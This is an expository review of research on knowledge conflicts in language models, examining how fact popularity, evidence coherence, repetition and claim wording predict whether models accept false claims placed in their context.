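# How fact popularity and evidence coherence predict whether language models accept claims that contradict what they know

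## Stored knowledge, contrary text and how acceptance is measured

A large language model can take a fact from its weights, the numerical parameters it learned in training, or from its prompt, which may include a document, a search result or a user's remark before the question. Researchers call a disagreement between the two a knowledge conflict, and they run experiments to learn which source the answer comes from and what predicts it. The two most studied predictors are how well known the fact is and how coherent the contrary text is.

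The basic experiment compares a model's answers with and without false text in the prompt. Li, Chen and Tong (2025), in *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, tested about 200 capitals with three prompts, each run separately. The first prompt was just a sentence to complete, such as "The name of the capital city of France is". The second put one false sentence in front, made of the same words ending in "Beijing". The third instead put a whole paragraph in front, which described Beijing as the heart of France and its centre of politics, arts and commerce. Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, gave the right capital 94.6% of the time with no false text, 16.8% of the time after the false sentence, and never after the paragraph.

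Models differ a good deal on the middle prompt. Microsoft's Phi-2 still gave the right capital 61.6% of the time after the false sentence, though it too fell to zero after the paragraph. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) compared a sentence with a paragraph across 31 open models and six kinds of fact. The paragraph raised the share of replies that repeated the false answer in every model, by between 1 and 57 percentage points, with a median of 19. We can't yet attribute this increase to the paragraph's argument, because the paragraph is also longer, names Beijing three times, and leads into a differently worded question.

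### Which side should win

Stored knowledge, which many papers call parametric knowledge or parametric memory, is what a model can answer from its weights alone. Context is the text in the prompt before the question. A contrary claim is a statement in the context that contradicts the model's stored answer. A bare assertion is a contrary claim with no supporting detail, such as the single sentence about Beijing. The paragraph is an example of a contrary passage.

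Text is "contrary" here if it contradicts the model's stored answer, even when that answer is wrong. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) gives an example about who produced the 1963 film *The Cardinal*. The stored answer was Martin Ransohoff, and the contrary passage correctly named Otto Preminger.

In retrieval-augmented generation, a search component finds passages relevant to the user's question and adds them to the prompt so that the model can answer from them. Developers often want the model to follow these passages when they contradict its stored knowledge. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of a model trained before the 2026 football World Cup final, which has Argentina stored as world champions. One sentence reporting Spain's victory ought to be enough to change its answer. The same readiness to accept the text is a fault when the sentence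 is false, whether an attacker planted it or the search component fetched the wrong page.

Retrieved text can both correct and mislead the same model. In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) gave a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 the top Wikipedia search result for each of about 14,000 questions. The passage turned a wrong answer into a right one for 17% of the questions and a right answer into a wrong one for 10%. It contained the correct answer in 88% of the first group and 14% of the second. Always following the context would be wrong for many users, as would never following it. Li and colleagues accordingly leave the choice of source to the user and the application, and built a method that can shift a model toward either its context or its stored knowledge.

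### The standard procedure

Most experiments go through the same four steps. The version by Xie and colleagues is typical:

1. Ask the question with no context. The reply is the closed-book answer, and it counts as the model's stored answer.
2. Pick a rival answer of the same type, a person for a person or a city for a city, and build a text that asserts it. This may be a bare assertion, a name swap (an existing passage with only the answer's name replaced) or a passage that another model writes from scratch.
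3. Put the text in front of the question and ask again.
4. Classify the new reply as stored, contrary or other.

Each step involves a choice that is easy to miss. At the first step, Xie and colleagues discarded the questions to which a model replied "Unknown", which for ChatGPT were 11.0% of one large set. They kept the 44.4% that ChatGPT answered wrongly, because they reasoned that a wrong answer is also stored in the model's weights. Nearly half of the answers they kept as ChatGPT's "stored knowledge" were therefore false.

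The last step is hard because a free-form reply can mention both names. Xie and colleagues avoided this by having models choose between the stored answer, the contrary answer and "Uncertain". Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, let the models write freely and searched the reply for each name, but ignored fragments shorter than six characters, so the search could miss a short surname. Li and colleagues checked only whether the reply was the true answer. Their 16.8% for Llama 3 is the share of replies that gave the true answer, but the other 83.2% may include replies that were neither Paris nor Beijing.

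A careful design also needs to control for the mere presence of text. *Entity-swapped* question sets from 2021 are still in use, and *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) runs each question in four forms: with no context, with the original passage, with the swapped passage, and with a passage that belongs to a different question. The fourth form matters because irrelevant text can also stop a model from giving its stored answer. When Xie and colleagues gave ChatGPT only one irrelevant passage, which contradicted nothing, it returned its stored answer just 9.8% of the time and mostly said it was uncertain.

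### The memorization ratio

Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, introduced the usual summary number. They took passages that answered a question, replaced the answer's name throughout (the United States now declared war on Taiwan in 1917, where the original had Germany), and counted how often a question-answering model gave the original name, the substitute or something else. The memorization ratio is

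M = stored / (stored + contrary).

M runs from 0, when the model never keeps its stored answer over the contrary one, to 1, when it always does. Suppose a model answers 100 questions alongside contrary text and gives 30 stored answers, 60 contrary answers and 10 others. Then M = 30 / (30 + 60) = 0.33, which excludes the 10 other answers. A second common measure, the context-following rate, divides the contrary answers by all the questions, giving 60 / 100 = 60%.

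The omission can mislead badly. Here is the same model beside two other invented ones:

| | Stored | Contrary | Other | M | Context-following rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 30 | 60 | 10 | 0.33 | 60% |
| Model B | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Model C | 5 | 10 | 85 | 0.33 | 10% |

Models A and B gave the same number of stored answers. B appears more resistant on the ratio because it more often gave neither the stored answer nor the contradicting one. Model C has the same ratio as A but rarely gives either answer.

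A ratio is safe to interpret only alongside the number of replies that gave neither answer, because that number can be large in real experiments. In the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, a model trained on Natural Questions, a standard set of search queries, rarely gave the substitute more than 50% of the time and gave the original at most 20% of the time. About 30% of replies or more therefore gave neither, although the model had answered every one of these questions correctly before the swap. The rate varies among current models. In one condition of the test by Jeripity Venkata, DeepSeek V3 gave neither answer in 25.5% of cases, compared with 0.7% to 5.9% for the four other models.

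### Popularity and its stand-ins

The popularity predictor is based on the idea that a model stores a fact more firmly the more often the fact appeared in training. The training text of most commercial models is secret, so researchers outside the companies can't count how often a fact appeared and use proxies instead.

The most common measure of a fact's popularity is Wikipedia page views, which comes from PopQA, a question set built by Mallen and colleagues. They drew facts at random from Wikidata, Wikipedia's companion database. Each fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as a film, "director" and a person. They wrote a template for each of 16 relations to turn the triples into about 14,000 questions ("Who was the director of ...?"), and labelled each question with the monthly page views of its subject. They preferred page views to counts in a training corpus because linking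 names across billions of words takes a lot of computation and gives noisy results. They also wanted a measure that depends only on the question, so that a system could use it to decide whether to search before it had an answer. They acknowledge that page views change over time and may not match how often people write about a subject.

"Popular" is a relative term in this literature. Jeripity Venkata sorted 450 PopQA questions into three equal tiers by their subjects' monthly views. The lowest tier ranges from 27 to 373 views and the highest from 2,893 to 492,490, so even the highest tier includes subjects that are hardly famous.

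Fouilhé and colleagues instead used the logarithm of how often each country's name appears in a mixed collection of web pages, news and Wikipedia text. This measure can be applied equally to models with public and secret training data, but it counts strings of letters, so the figure for the country Jordan also includes basketball players and rivers of that name. When the training corpus is public, researchers can count mentions directly. Kandpal and colleagues found that accuracy rose strongly with the number of training documents that mention the relevant entity. Instead of frequency, some studies use the probability that the model assigns to its own answer, which measures its confidence rather than its exposure.

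Later work builds on Mallen and colleagues' findings about recall, though the models they tested are now old. GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA questions correctly closed-book. On the 4,000 least popular questions, it scored 19%, while an open model with 20 billion parameters scored 16% and one with 6 billion scored 15%. Larger models had improved mostly on popular subjects. The correlation between the logarithm of page views and a correct answer was about 0.4 for GPT-3 and 0.1 for one of the smallest models. This correlation also varied by relation. On questions about colour, models tended to answer "red". On questions about a subject's country, accuracy was high and showed no popularity trend, probably because a model can often guess the country from the name.

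Frequency still matters in 2026. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for scholarly references on 24 topics and checked whether the references were real. Their fitted curve is

quality = σ(α log₁₀ P + β log₁₀ S + γ),

where P is the number of parameters, S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, σ is an S-shaped function between 0 and 1, and the Greek letters α, β and γ are fitted constants. On the logarithmic scale a tenfold increase in coverage adds the same amount inside the brackets wherever it starts. For 16 models of known size the formula explains 60% of the variance. S also reflects how many different facts a topic contains, so it is a rough gauge of how often a model met any one of them.

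The claim "The capital of Poland is London" involves three names, each with its own popularity: the subject (Poland), the stored answer (Warsaw) and the claimed answer (London). The PopQA data card on Hugging Face lists page views for the subject and the true answer in separate fields. The experimenter chooses the claimed answer and has to look up its popularity separately, as Longpre and colleagues did when they drew substitute answers from chosen ranges of page views. A finding that models resist contradictions of popular facts nearly always refers to the subject's popularity. It leaves open whether models accept a famous false answer more readily than an obscure one.

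### Giving up a fact, or never having had it

Rare facts pose a problem for every result about popularity and acceptance. If a model never stored who wrote an obscure novel, a false sentence about the author contradicts no stored answer. When the model then gives the false answer, the experimenter may wrongly record that it abandoned stored knowledge.

A hypothetical example shows how large the illusion can be. Suppose a model knows 90 of 100 popular facts and 20 of 100 rare ones. When the context contradicts a fact it knows, it keeps its stored answer 40% of the time, whether the fact is popular or rare. In all other cases it repeats the context. It gives 36 stored and 64 contrary answers on the popular facts (M = 0.36), and 8 stored and 92 contrary answers on the rare ones (M = 0.08). The model therefore appears to keep its stored answer 4.5 times as often on popular facts as on rare ones.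 If only the facts it knew are counted, the ratio is 0.40 in both groups.

Fouilhé and colleagues found that small models almost never gave a book's true author after a contradiction. This is not evidence that the models deferred to the context, because the GPT-2 models and all the Pythia models up to 2.8 billion parameters named the right author 0% of the time even without a contradiction. On capitals and official languages, models from 1.4 billion parameters up got at least 85% right without a contradiction, so a switch to the false answer on those questions does show a change of answer.

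One remedy is to test only facts that the model has shown it knows, but none of the ways researchers do this is fully reliable. Longpre and colleagues kept questions that a model had answered correctly when given the original passage, but a model can do that by reading the answer in the passage. This helps explain why the memorization ratio dropped sharply on questions whose answers were absent from the model's training set. Xie and colleagues improved on this by starting from the model's closed-book answer and discarding questions on which its answer changed when it was shown its own supporting text. But they kept wrong answers, so they may have kept some guesses, which contrary text could easily displace. Keeping only correct closed-book answers is stricter, but it removes many questions about rare facts, where data is already scarce. At 19% accuracy, GPT-3 would leave about 760 of the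 4,000 rarest PopQA questions, including any lucky guesses.

Newer models reduce the problem but don't remove it. On the 450 questions Jeripity Venkata used, GPT-5.5 was right closed-book 62% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 52%. In a test that reminded the model of its earlier answer, Llama 4 Maverick accepted the contrary claim on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong closed-book and 56.6% of those it had got right. For the other four models the gap was small and could be chance, but three of them accepted nearly every contrary claim, so any gap would have to be small.

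Even a wrong closed-book answer does not prove that a model hasn't stored the fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia in two ways. The first test checked whether a fact was stored in the weights by giving the model the original article text up to the point where the fact appears and having it supply the missing piece. The second asked plain questions about the fact, in two wordings and in both directions (from subject to object and back). Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5% of the facts from the most viewed pages and 94.5% of those from the least viewed. When it answered without reasoning first, it could recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had stored but only 63.3% of the rare ones. Reasoning raised the figure for rare facts by 20.1 points. So the way an experimenter asks for a fact can determine whether the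 same model has an answer for contrary text to contradict, most often when the fact is rare.

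## Swapped names and written-out passages: the experiments on coherence

Coherence is the degree to which all parts of a passage fit the claim it makes. Researchers came to treat it as a predictor because two sets of experiments gave opposite results. When Longpre and colleagues swapped names in passages in 2021, question-answering models often still gave the original answer. Two years later, Xie and colleagues had ChatGPT write whole new passages supporting a contrary answer, and the models they tested accepted nearly all of them. Xie and colleagues attributed the difference to coherence, as does Jeripity Venkata. But a passage written from scratch differs from a name swap in several other ways, and some models rarely keep the stored answer even after a name swap.

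### Name swaps in fine-tuned models

Longpre and colleagues used T5, an early language model from Google. They fine-tuned it, or trained it further, on the single task of answering questions from a passage. During this training, a search component retrieved one passage per question. At test time they bypassed the search and gave the model a passage that contained the answer, first unchanged and then with the answer replaced. Software identified answers that were people, places, organisations, dates or numbers, and drew each replacement at random from other answers of the same type. In one passage, the fashion designer Mary Quant replaced Saint Peter as guardian of the gates of heaven.

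The model trained on Natural Questions kept the original answer at most 20% of the time, but one trained on NewsQA, a set of questions about news articles, kept it up to 75% of the time. Both kept it most often on questions from their own training sets or on similar ones. On questions whose answers had appeared in training, the memorization ratio also rose with model size, from below 15% for a T5 with 60 million parameters to at least 50% for one with 11 billion.

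Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022), in *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, studied T5-based models similar to those in these experiments and concluded that most of their stored knowledge came from fine-tuning, not from the general training before it. A model that ignored "Taiwan" in the passage and answered "Germany" may well have seen the same question paired with "Germany" during fine-tuning. Chatbots usually haven't been trained this way on the exact question, so the 20% and 75% figures are weak evidence of how firmly a chatbot holds a fact.

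Many replies matched neither the original answer nor its substitute, and Longpre and colleagues read 40 of them. Nearly half (47.5%) gave an answer that appeared nowhere in the passage. For instance, when a swap made the passage say that "El Pollo Loco" means "Chile", the model replied "the oiled bird". Only 7.5% were the original answer in a form that strict matching had missed. Even when the researchers replaced the answer with another name for the same thing, such as Simon Peter for Saint Peter, at least 15% of replies matched neither name. However, 40% of the ones they read from this test were the right name in another form.

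Chen and colleagues repeated the name swaps with a system that reads up to 100 retrieved passages and generates one answer from all of them. They replaced the answer in every passage that mentioned it, which on Natural Questions was about 17 of the 100 on average. The memorization ratio was 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. They also varied the number of passages in training and at test time separately. These are some of their results on Natural Questions:

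| Passages per question in training | Passages at test time | Questions whose retrieved passages contained the answer | Memorization ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 48.5% | 14.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 72.9% | 4.8% |
| 100 | 1 | 88.7% | 1.5% |
| 100 | 100 | 88.7% | 3.6% |

Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in ratios to what the model learned in training. If the single retrieved passage lacks the answer half the time, the model gets many questions right only by supplying the answer from its weights. If the answer is nearly always somewhere in the text, copying from the text is a good strategy. The number of agreeing passages at test time is not the main cause, at least on Natural Questions, because the model trained on 100 passages and tested on one had the lowest ratio of the four. On TriviaQA the extra passages may also have had an effect, since the ratio was 13.3% with one passage at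 test time and 8.5% with 100. Longpre and colleagues had already found that less relevant passages in training led to more memorization.

All of these passages were made by swapping names, which can make a passage incoherent. Longpre and colleagues also retrained their model with swapped passages mixed into the training data, and its ratio on new questions with familiar answers fell from 27.1% to 1.9%, even though the test passages were as incoherent as before. So incoherence alone doesn't make a model keep its stored answer. It can only matter in a model that still has some tendency after training to answer from its weights.

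Another of their tests suggests that a bad enough mismatch does affect such a model's answers. They replaced answers with ones of the wrong type, for example making the United Nations the guardian of the gates of heaven. When the original answer was a date or a number and the replacement was a name, the model gave the original at least 83% of the time. It accepted the replacement more readily when the original was a person, place or organisation. On questions whose answers had not appeared in training, it rarely gave the original, regardless of the mismatch.

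### Passages written to fit the claim

Xie and colleagues suspected that models kept their stored answers after a name swap because the swap was easy to detect. One of their questions, "Who composed *Orlando finto pazzo*?", illustrates their method for producing better contrary text.

The researchers first asked the model for an answer in one paragraph and its reasons in a second. The model answered "Antonio Vivaldi" and added that he was an Italian Baroque composer known for violin concertos, whose opera premiered in Venice in 1714. The researchers treated this whole background paragraph as the model's stored knowledge because they saw the name as only its conclusion.

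The researchers drew each rival answer from the true answers to other PopQA questions about the same relation. For the opera Orlando finto pazzo, they drew Yasunori Mitsuda, a composer of video game music. They put his name into a template to make the sentence "Yasunori Mitsuda was the composer of Orlando finto pazzo", and asked ChatGPT to write a short piece of evidence for it. The prompt allowed invention as long as the result was realistic. ChatGPT wrote that Mitsuda was known for game soundtracks, that the opera's director had approached him, that he had spent months studying Italian opera, and that the work had opened at La Scala in Milan in 2019 to critical acclaim.

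A name swap in the first paragraph would instead have made Mitsuda an Italian of the Baroque era with a premiere in 1714. Both texts are grammatical and make the same false claim, but in the generated one, the dates, places and career all fit that claim.

The researchers then ran two checks. First, they used DeBERTa, a model trained to classify whether one text implies another, and kept a question only if each paragraph supported its own answer. They judged 200 examples by hand and found DeBERTa right on 99% of them. The second was the consistency check described earlier, in which a model had to keep its answer after reading its own background paragraph. This removed between 2.3% of answers (Llama 2 70B) and 16.6% (Vicuna-33B). Of PopQA's 14,267 questions, about 7,900 remained for ChatGPT, 9,544 for GPT-4 and 3,787 for Vicuna-33B. The final test used the three-option question already described.

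With name swaps, many models kept their stored answers, especially ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Google's PaLM 2. In an example from Xie and colleagues, ChatGPT was given the sentence "London, USA's capital, has the Washington Monument" but still answered Washington D.C. when asked for the capital of the USA. They suggest that the monument and the country are both still strongly associated with Washington D.C., which makes it hard for the model to answer "London". The larger versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna kept their stored answers more often than the smaller ones. The researchers attribute this to greater sensitivity to incoherent sentences, but larger models might equally store the facts better.

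The same models accepted the generated passages. The most precise figures come from a condition in which a model read two contrary passages and nothing in support of its stored answer. The researchers ran it on PopQA and on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of reasoning, such as whether selfies are more dangerous than plague in modern times. These are the memorization ratios:

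| Model | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 3.7% | 2.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.9% | 13.0% |
| PaLM 2 | 15.8% | 18.1% |
| Qwen-7B | 2.3% | 9.5% |
| Llama 2 7B | 2.6% | 11.5% |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.0% | 11.6% |
| Vicuna-7B | 1.7% | 44.9% |
| Vicuna-33B | 4.6% | 32.1% |

The prompt in this condition told the model to answer from the information given "and your knowledge". The models could therefore use what they had stored, but on PopQA they nearly always followed the passages. The StrategyQA results are less clear. Vicuna-7B, which followed the passages most often on simple facts, kept its stored answer nearly half the time on StrategyQA. PaLM 2 chose "Uncertain" on 22.6% of the questions, and the ratio excludes those answers. The popular summary that models "nearly always" accept coherent text is based on questions about single facts.

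Xie and colleagues also read 50 cases in which a model kept its stored answer despite a generated passage that argued for another, and they could see a reason in 34. Some passages didn't contradict the stored answer. One argued that the horror film *The Fly* is a romance, for example, but it could be both. Others went against common sense, such as a passage on why snow is black. In a third group, the question gave the answer away, as when a passage said that EuroBasket 1953 was partly a cycling event. ChatGPT wrote all of these passages fluently and built each one around its claim, so a well-made passage can still fail because its claim is absurd. Plausibility therefore needs to be kept separate from coherence.

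### What else changes with the passage

The comparison by Xie and colleagues is better evidence than a comparison between their results and those of 2021 because it holds the models constant, but it still changes several things at once. Another of their questions asks for the capital of the Kingdom of France. The model's own paragraph names Paris twice and calls it the capital once, in passing, while explaining why its location suited a seat of government. The generated paragraph opens with the flat statement that the capital is Néma, a town in Mauritania. It cites the official website of the French government, mentions a royal palace, and ends with the claim that there is "no doubt". It names Néma three times and calls it the capital four times.

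Swapping the name in the Paris paragraph would produce a text with one indirect statement of the false claim, next to details that fit Paris. The generated paragraph states the claim directly four times and appeals to an official source. If a model accepts Néma after reading the generated paragraph but not the swapped one, the fit of the details is only one possible reason. Another is that the model copies whichever city the text most often and most plainly calls the capital.

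The two kinds of text may also differ in how often their claims are true. Some of the generated passages argue for true claims, as the one about *The Cardinal* did, while Xie and colleagues made the name-swapped passages false by replacing the correct answer with a random one. A model might accept a true correction partly because its weights hold some trace of the right answer. Xie and colleagues also describe the DeBERTa check only for the generated passages, so some of the swapped passages may support their new answer so weakly that even a careful human would hesitate to accept it.

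We can discard the explanation that name swaps produce ungrammatical sentences. Longpre and colleagues rated 80 to 100 examples of each kind by hand. They judged the name grammatical in 84% of ordinary swaps and 98% of swaps where the replacement was chosen by popularity, compared with 98% of the untouched originals. They also marked the words in each passage that answered the question, and in 82% of the swaps they marked the substitute, so people could usually see which answer the altered text supported. But the fluency rating measures only whether a name fits its sentence grammatically, so a sentence that puts Mary Quant at the gates of heaven would pass, as would one that describes Mitsuda as Baroque.

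Later work uses the word "coherent" for text quite unlike a researched article. GPT-4o wrote the template for the Beijing paragraph in the experiment by Li and colleagues, and the researchers inserted names into it. Their paragraph on the basketball player LeBron James says that he plays tennis, has become synonymous with excellence in tennis, has dominated the world of tennis and has a passion for tennis. It mentions no tournament, opponent or date. The paragraph is coherent because every sentence agrees with the claim, but it offers no evidence. Even so, across six small open models and six kinds of fact, the average share of correct answers was 0% to 2% after such a paragraph, compared with 11% to 32% after a single false sentence.

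This suggests that models accept a claim without being given reasons, as long as the text is consistent with it. They could also be accepting it because the word "tennis" appears four times. A test to separate these explanations would keep the length, the number of times the answer appears and the wording of the question the same, and change only how well the other details fit. For example, it could replace the interview and the 2019 premiere in the passage about Mitsuda with equally long details from Vivaldi's life. Neither Xie and colleagues nor Li and colleagues ran a test of this kind.

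### Length, repetition and the form of the question

Fouilhé and colleagues came closer, because they varied several of these features one at a time. They set out to repeat a 2023 experiment on world capitals by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick and extended it to 31 open models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families, ranging from 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Besides capitals, they tested athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters and founders, and official languages. To compare a false sentence with a coherent passage, they used the prompts by Li and colleagues, in which the passage runs to about 120 tokens (the words and word fragments a model processes).

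The passage added between 1 and 57 points, depending mostly on where each model started. GPT-2 medium already repeated the false answer 94% of the time after the bare sentence, so the passage could add little. The 8-billion-parameter base model of Qwen3 rose from 39% to 97%. After the passage, 27 of the 31 models were at 90% or above. The clearest exceptions were the three Ministral-3 models trained to follow instructions, which reached 71% to 76%.

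To find out whether the content of the passage matters, the researchers replaced it with text that has nothing to do with the claim. They put the bare assertion first, then a paragraph of about the same length on the biology of plant cells, then the question. Their most striking results come from Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, and especially from the version with 2.8 billion parameters. The table shows how often that model gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one:

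| Text before the question | False capital preferred |
|---|---|
| False claim alone | 29% |
| False claim, then biology | 93% |
| Biology, then false claim | 41% |
| False claim, then true sentences about other capitals | 41% |
| Denial of the false claim alone ("is not London") | 9% |
| Denial, then biology | 64% |

On this model, a paragraph about plant cells increased acceptance of the false capital as much as a supporting paragraph would be expected to. Nobody has a good explanation for this result. Length alone doesn't explain it, because the same paragraph had much less influence when it came before the claim. It is also hard to explain as the model copying whatever it read last, since the claim had less influence when it was right next to the question.

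A denial such as "The capital of Poland is not London" is consistent with what the model has stored, yet with biology text in between, the model preferred London to Warsaw in 64% of such cases. Chen and colleagues had found something similar. They changed sentences such as "the 1995 Bills won the AFC East" to say that the team did not win, might win or will win, and asked when the Bills had last won their division. On questions where they had altered every sentence containing the answer, the system, given 100 passages, still gave the original answer 71% of the time after "did not" and 84% after "might". That answer was also the stored one, so it could have come from the weights. But the same system gave the stored answer only 2.4% of the time when a swap had removed the name from the text, which makes copying more likely. If a model copies a name regardless of what the sentence means, its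 answer is unlikely to depend on how well the rest of the passage fits.

Repetition had a strong effect on its own. When Fouilhé and colleagues stated the false claim twice in a row, with no supporting text, every size of Pythia preferred the false capital 85% to 97% of the time. Stating it four or eight times added little. In these models, repeating one sentence was enough to produce the kind of acceptance that other experiments attribute to coherence.

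This does not rule out coherence, because length alone does not explain the results in the other model families. Outside Pythia, the biology paragraph helped the false claim in some models and hurt it in others. It added 22.8 points for one of the Ministral-3 reasoning models but subtracted 28.2 points for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 and 38.8 for the smallest Ministral-3 base model. Even within Pythia, the two smallest versions gave fewer false answers as the filler grew longer. The coherent passage, by contrast, worked in the same direction on all 31 models, so something in its content, or something else its prompts have in common, must matter. Repetition remains a candidate, because the researchers tested it only on Pythia.

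The form of the question may also explain these gains. In the prompts by Li and colleagues, only the coherent passage is followed by a question and the word "Answer" before the sentence to complete. Fouilhé and colleagues found that after the same one-sentence claim, Qwen3-14B preferred the true capital 71% of the time when it had a plain sentence to complete, 95% when that sentence began with "Of course", and 0% when it had a question to answer. This model's gain from the coherent passage was 47 points, so the change in the question could account for all of it. I would not treat the size of any of these gains as a measure of coherence, although the agreement in direction across so many models is unlikely to be chance.

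Coherence may make little difference for the strongest commercial models. Jeripity Venkata put one bare sentence in front of PopQA questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it 99.1%, 98.4% and 97.6% of the time. A coherent passage could hardly improve on those rates, so coherence is not required in this setting.

### How the claim is worded

If a single sentence can be enough, its wording may matter too. Du, Kümpel and colleagues (2026), in *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It*, tested this without adding any supporting passage. They took 3,462 facts from PopQA, chose a false answer for each, and worded each false claim in 19 ways, for 65,778 items. One version states plainly that the capital of France is London. Others put the claim as a command ("Remember that London is the capital of France"), attribute it to an authority such as the World Factbook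 or to the speaker's brother, hedge it with "might", turn it into a question, or address it to a child.

After reading the claim, each model answered two separate yes-or-no questions, whether Paris is the capital and whether London is. The researchers counted it as following the context only if it answered no to the first and yes to the second. They used only facts on which the same model had answered both questions correctly without first reading a claim, which is a stricter test of knowledge than most. They started with 18 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 families and dropped two that answered correctly on too few facts. Their "context-following rate" leaves out replies that match neither the claim nor the original fact, so it equals one minus the memorization ratio, not the context-following rate defined earlier.

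For each model, the researchers ranked the 19 wordings by how often the model followed them, then tested which ones ranked higher or lower on average than chance would explain. Child-directed speech, commands, formal language, appeals to authority, suppositions and emotional appeals ranked higher. Counterfactuals, reports of someone else's belief, hedged claims and questions ranked lower. Expressions of certainty such as "definitely" were in neither group. Because the test uses ranks, it shows which wordings consistently do better but not by how much.

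Some of these results have little to do with persuasion. A user who writes "Suppose London is the capital of France" and then asks for the capital probably wants to hear London. Neither "If Berlin weren't the capital of Germany, London would be the capital of France" nor "My brother believes the capital of France is London" asserts that London is the capital. Models that follow such sentences less often are reading them correctly, which is better than Pythia did with "is not London".

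Formal language and appeals to authority add no real evidence, but they are typical of generated passages. The paragraph about Néma mentions an official government website in its second sentence and reads like an encyclopedia throughout. A name swap keeps the tone of its source but adds no appeal to authority for the new answer. Some of the advantage of generated text over name swaps could therefore come from how the claim is presented. How much is unknown, because Du and colleagues varied one feature at a time in single sentences, not in full passages.

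The results also depended heavily on the model. In the Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, larger models generally followed the false claims less, which matches the trend found in T5 five years earlier. Qwen3 showed no such decline, and its instruction-tuned models followed the false claims under most wordings at every size. Instruction tuning usually made models follow the false claims less often, but it raised the rate by 18.1 points in Qwen3-8B. The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B kept its stored answer against most of the 19 wordings.

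## Popularity and its rivals as predictors

Coherence can matter little when the contradicting text is one plain sentence, so such texts are a good way to study how strongly a model's knowledge of a fact resists contradiction. Researchers usually expect models to accept contradictions of rare facts but not of common ones. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) tested this against actual counts from the training text.

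### Frequent countries and frequent cities

Yu and colleagues chose the Pythia models, in sizes up to 2.8 billion parameters, because their training text is public. They counted how often the names of countries and capitals appeared in the text's 210 million documents. Each prompt contained one false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", followed by a question asking for that country's capital. Pairing 248 countries with one another's capitals gave 62,992 prompts. They sorted these into ten equal groups by how often the country appeared, then sorted them again by how often the false city did. They also tested GPT-2, using the same counts to estimate how often the names appeared in its training text.

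The more often a country appeared, the more often the model kept its true capital. Models were also less likely to repeat a false capital with a frequent name, such as Beijing, than one with a rare name, such as Palikir, the capital of Micronesia. Since every country was paired with every city, this difference can't come from which countries the frequent names were paired with. Larger models kept the true capital more often overall, and they improved first on the most frequent countries and then on rarer ones.

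Yu and colleagues published these trends as curves, but Fouilhé and colleagues, who repeated the experiment in 2026, give figures for the country effect. Pythia 1.4B kept the true capital 10.8% of the time for the rarest tenth of countries and 67.1% for the most frequent tenth. Neither team removed capitals that the model didn't know, so ignorance could explain some of that gap, but not most of it. Without a contradiction, the model names at least 85% of capitals correctly. Even if all the unknown capitals belonged to the rarest countries, they would fill only the bottom tenth and half of the next. The rate still rose from 15.0% in the third-rarest tenth to 67.1% in the most frequent.

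In the original experiment, Pythia 1.4B gave the true capital on 43% of the prompts, the false one on 26%, and neither on the other 31%.

### Where the country effect disappears

Fouilhé and colleagues ran the test on 31 models and 218 countries, with the word counts described earlier in place of training counts. They said a model showed the effect if it met two conditions. The rank correlation between a country's frequency and the rate at which the model kept its capital had to be at least 0.3 (on a scale from −1 to 1), and the most frequent tenth of countries had to beat the rarest tenth by at least 5 percentage points. Seventeen models passed, including every Pythia above the smallest and six of the eight Qwen3 models with up to 8 billion parameters. The three largest Qwen3 models all failed. The table shows how often six of the 31 models kept the true capital:

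| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Most frequent tenth | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 10.8% | 67.1% | 0.57 |
| Qwen3 4B, base | 2.0% | 65.9% | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 14B, base | 25.3% | 24.0% | −0.02 |
| Qwen3 14B | 2.4% | 0.3% | 0.01 |
| Qwen3 32B | 11.4% | 9.3% | 0.07 |
| Ministral-3 14B, instruction-tuned | 62.6% | 93.4% | −0.04 |

Fouilhé and colleagues offer two explanations for the failures. Qwen3 trained on a reported 36 trillion tokens, 120 times as many as Pythia, and may have stored even rarely mentioned capitals so firmly that frequency no longer matters. Or the word counts may not match the word frequencies in Qwen3's training text, which is secret.

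The word counts are unlikely to be a poor guide to Qwen3's training text, because they predict the behaviour of the smaller Qwen3 models very well. The smallest Qwen3 base model has a rank correlation of 0.72, the highest of all 31 models. If the counts were badly wrong for that text, they should fail for the small models as well, unless the developers trained the different sizes on different text.

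The idea that models now store rare facts well has better support, but the amount of training text can't be the whole reason. The 4-billion-parameter base model was reportedly trained on as much text as the larger ones and still shows a gap of 64 points, so model size must also matter. The best evidence for firm storage comes from the 14-billion-parameter base model, which kept the true capital between 21% and 32% of the time in all ten groups. Frequently mentioned countries had plenty of room to do better than rare ones but did not.

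The other two large Qwen3 models are much weaker evidence. Qwen3 14B almost never kept any capital, famous or obscure, so there was little variation for frequency to predict. But its answers depend heavily on the wording, as the previous section described. So do those of Qwen3 32B, which preferred the true capital 2.1% of the time after a question and 95.2% after "Of course". The country effect might well return with a wording that led these models to prefer the true capital at an intermediate rate, but Fouilhé and colleagues ran the frequency test with only one wording.

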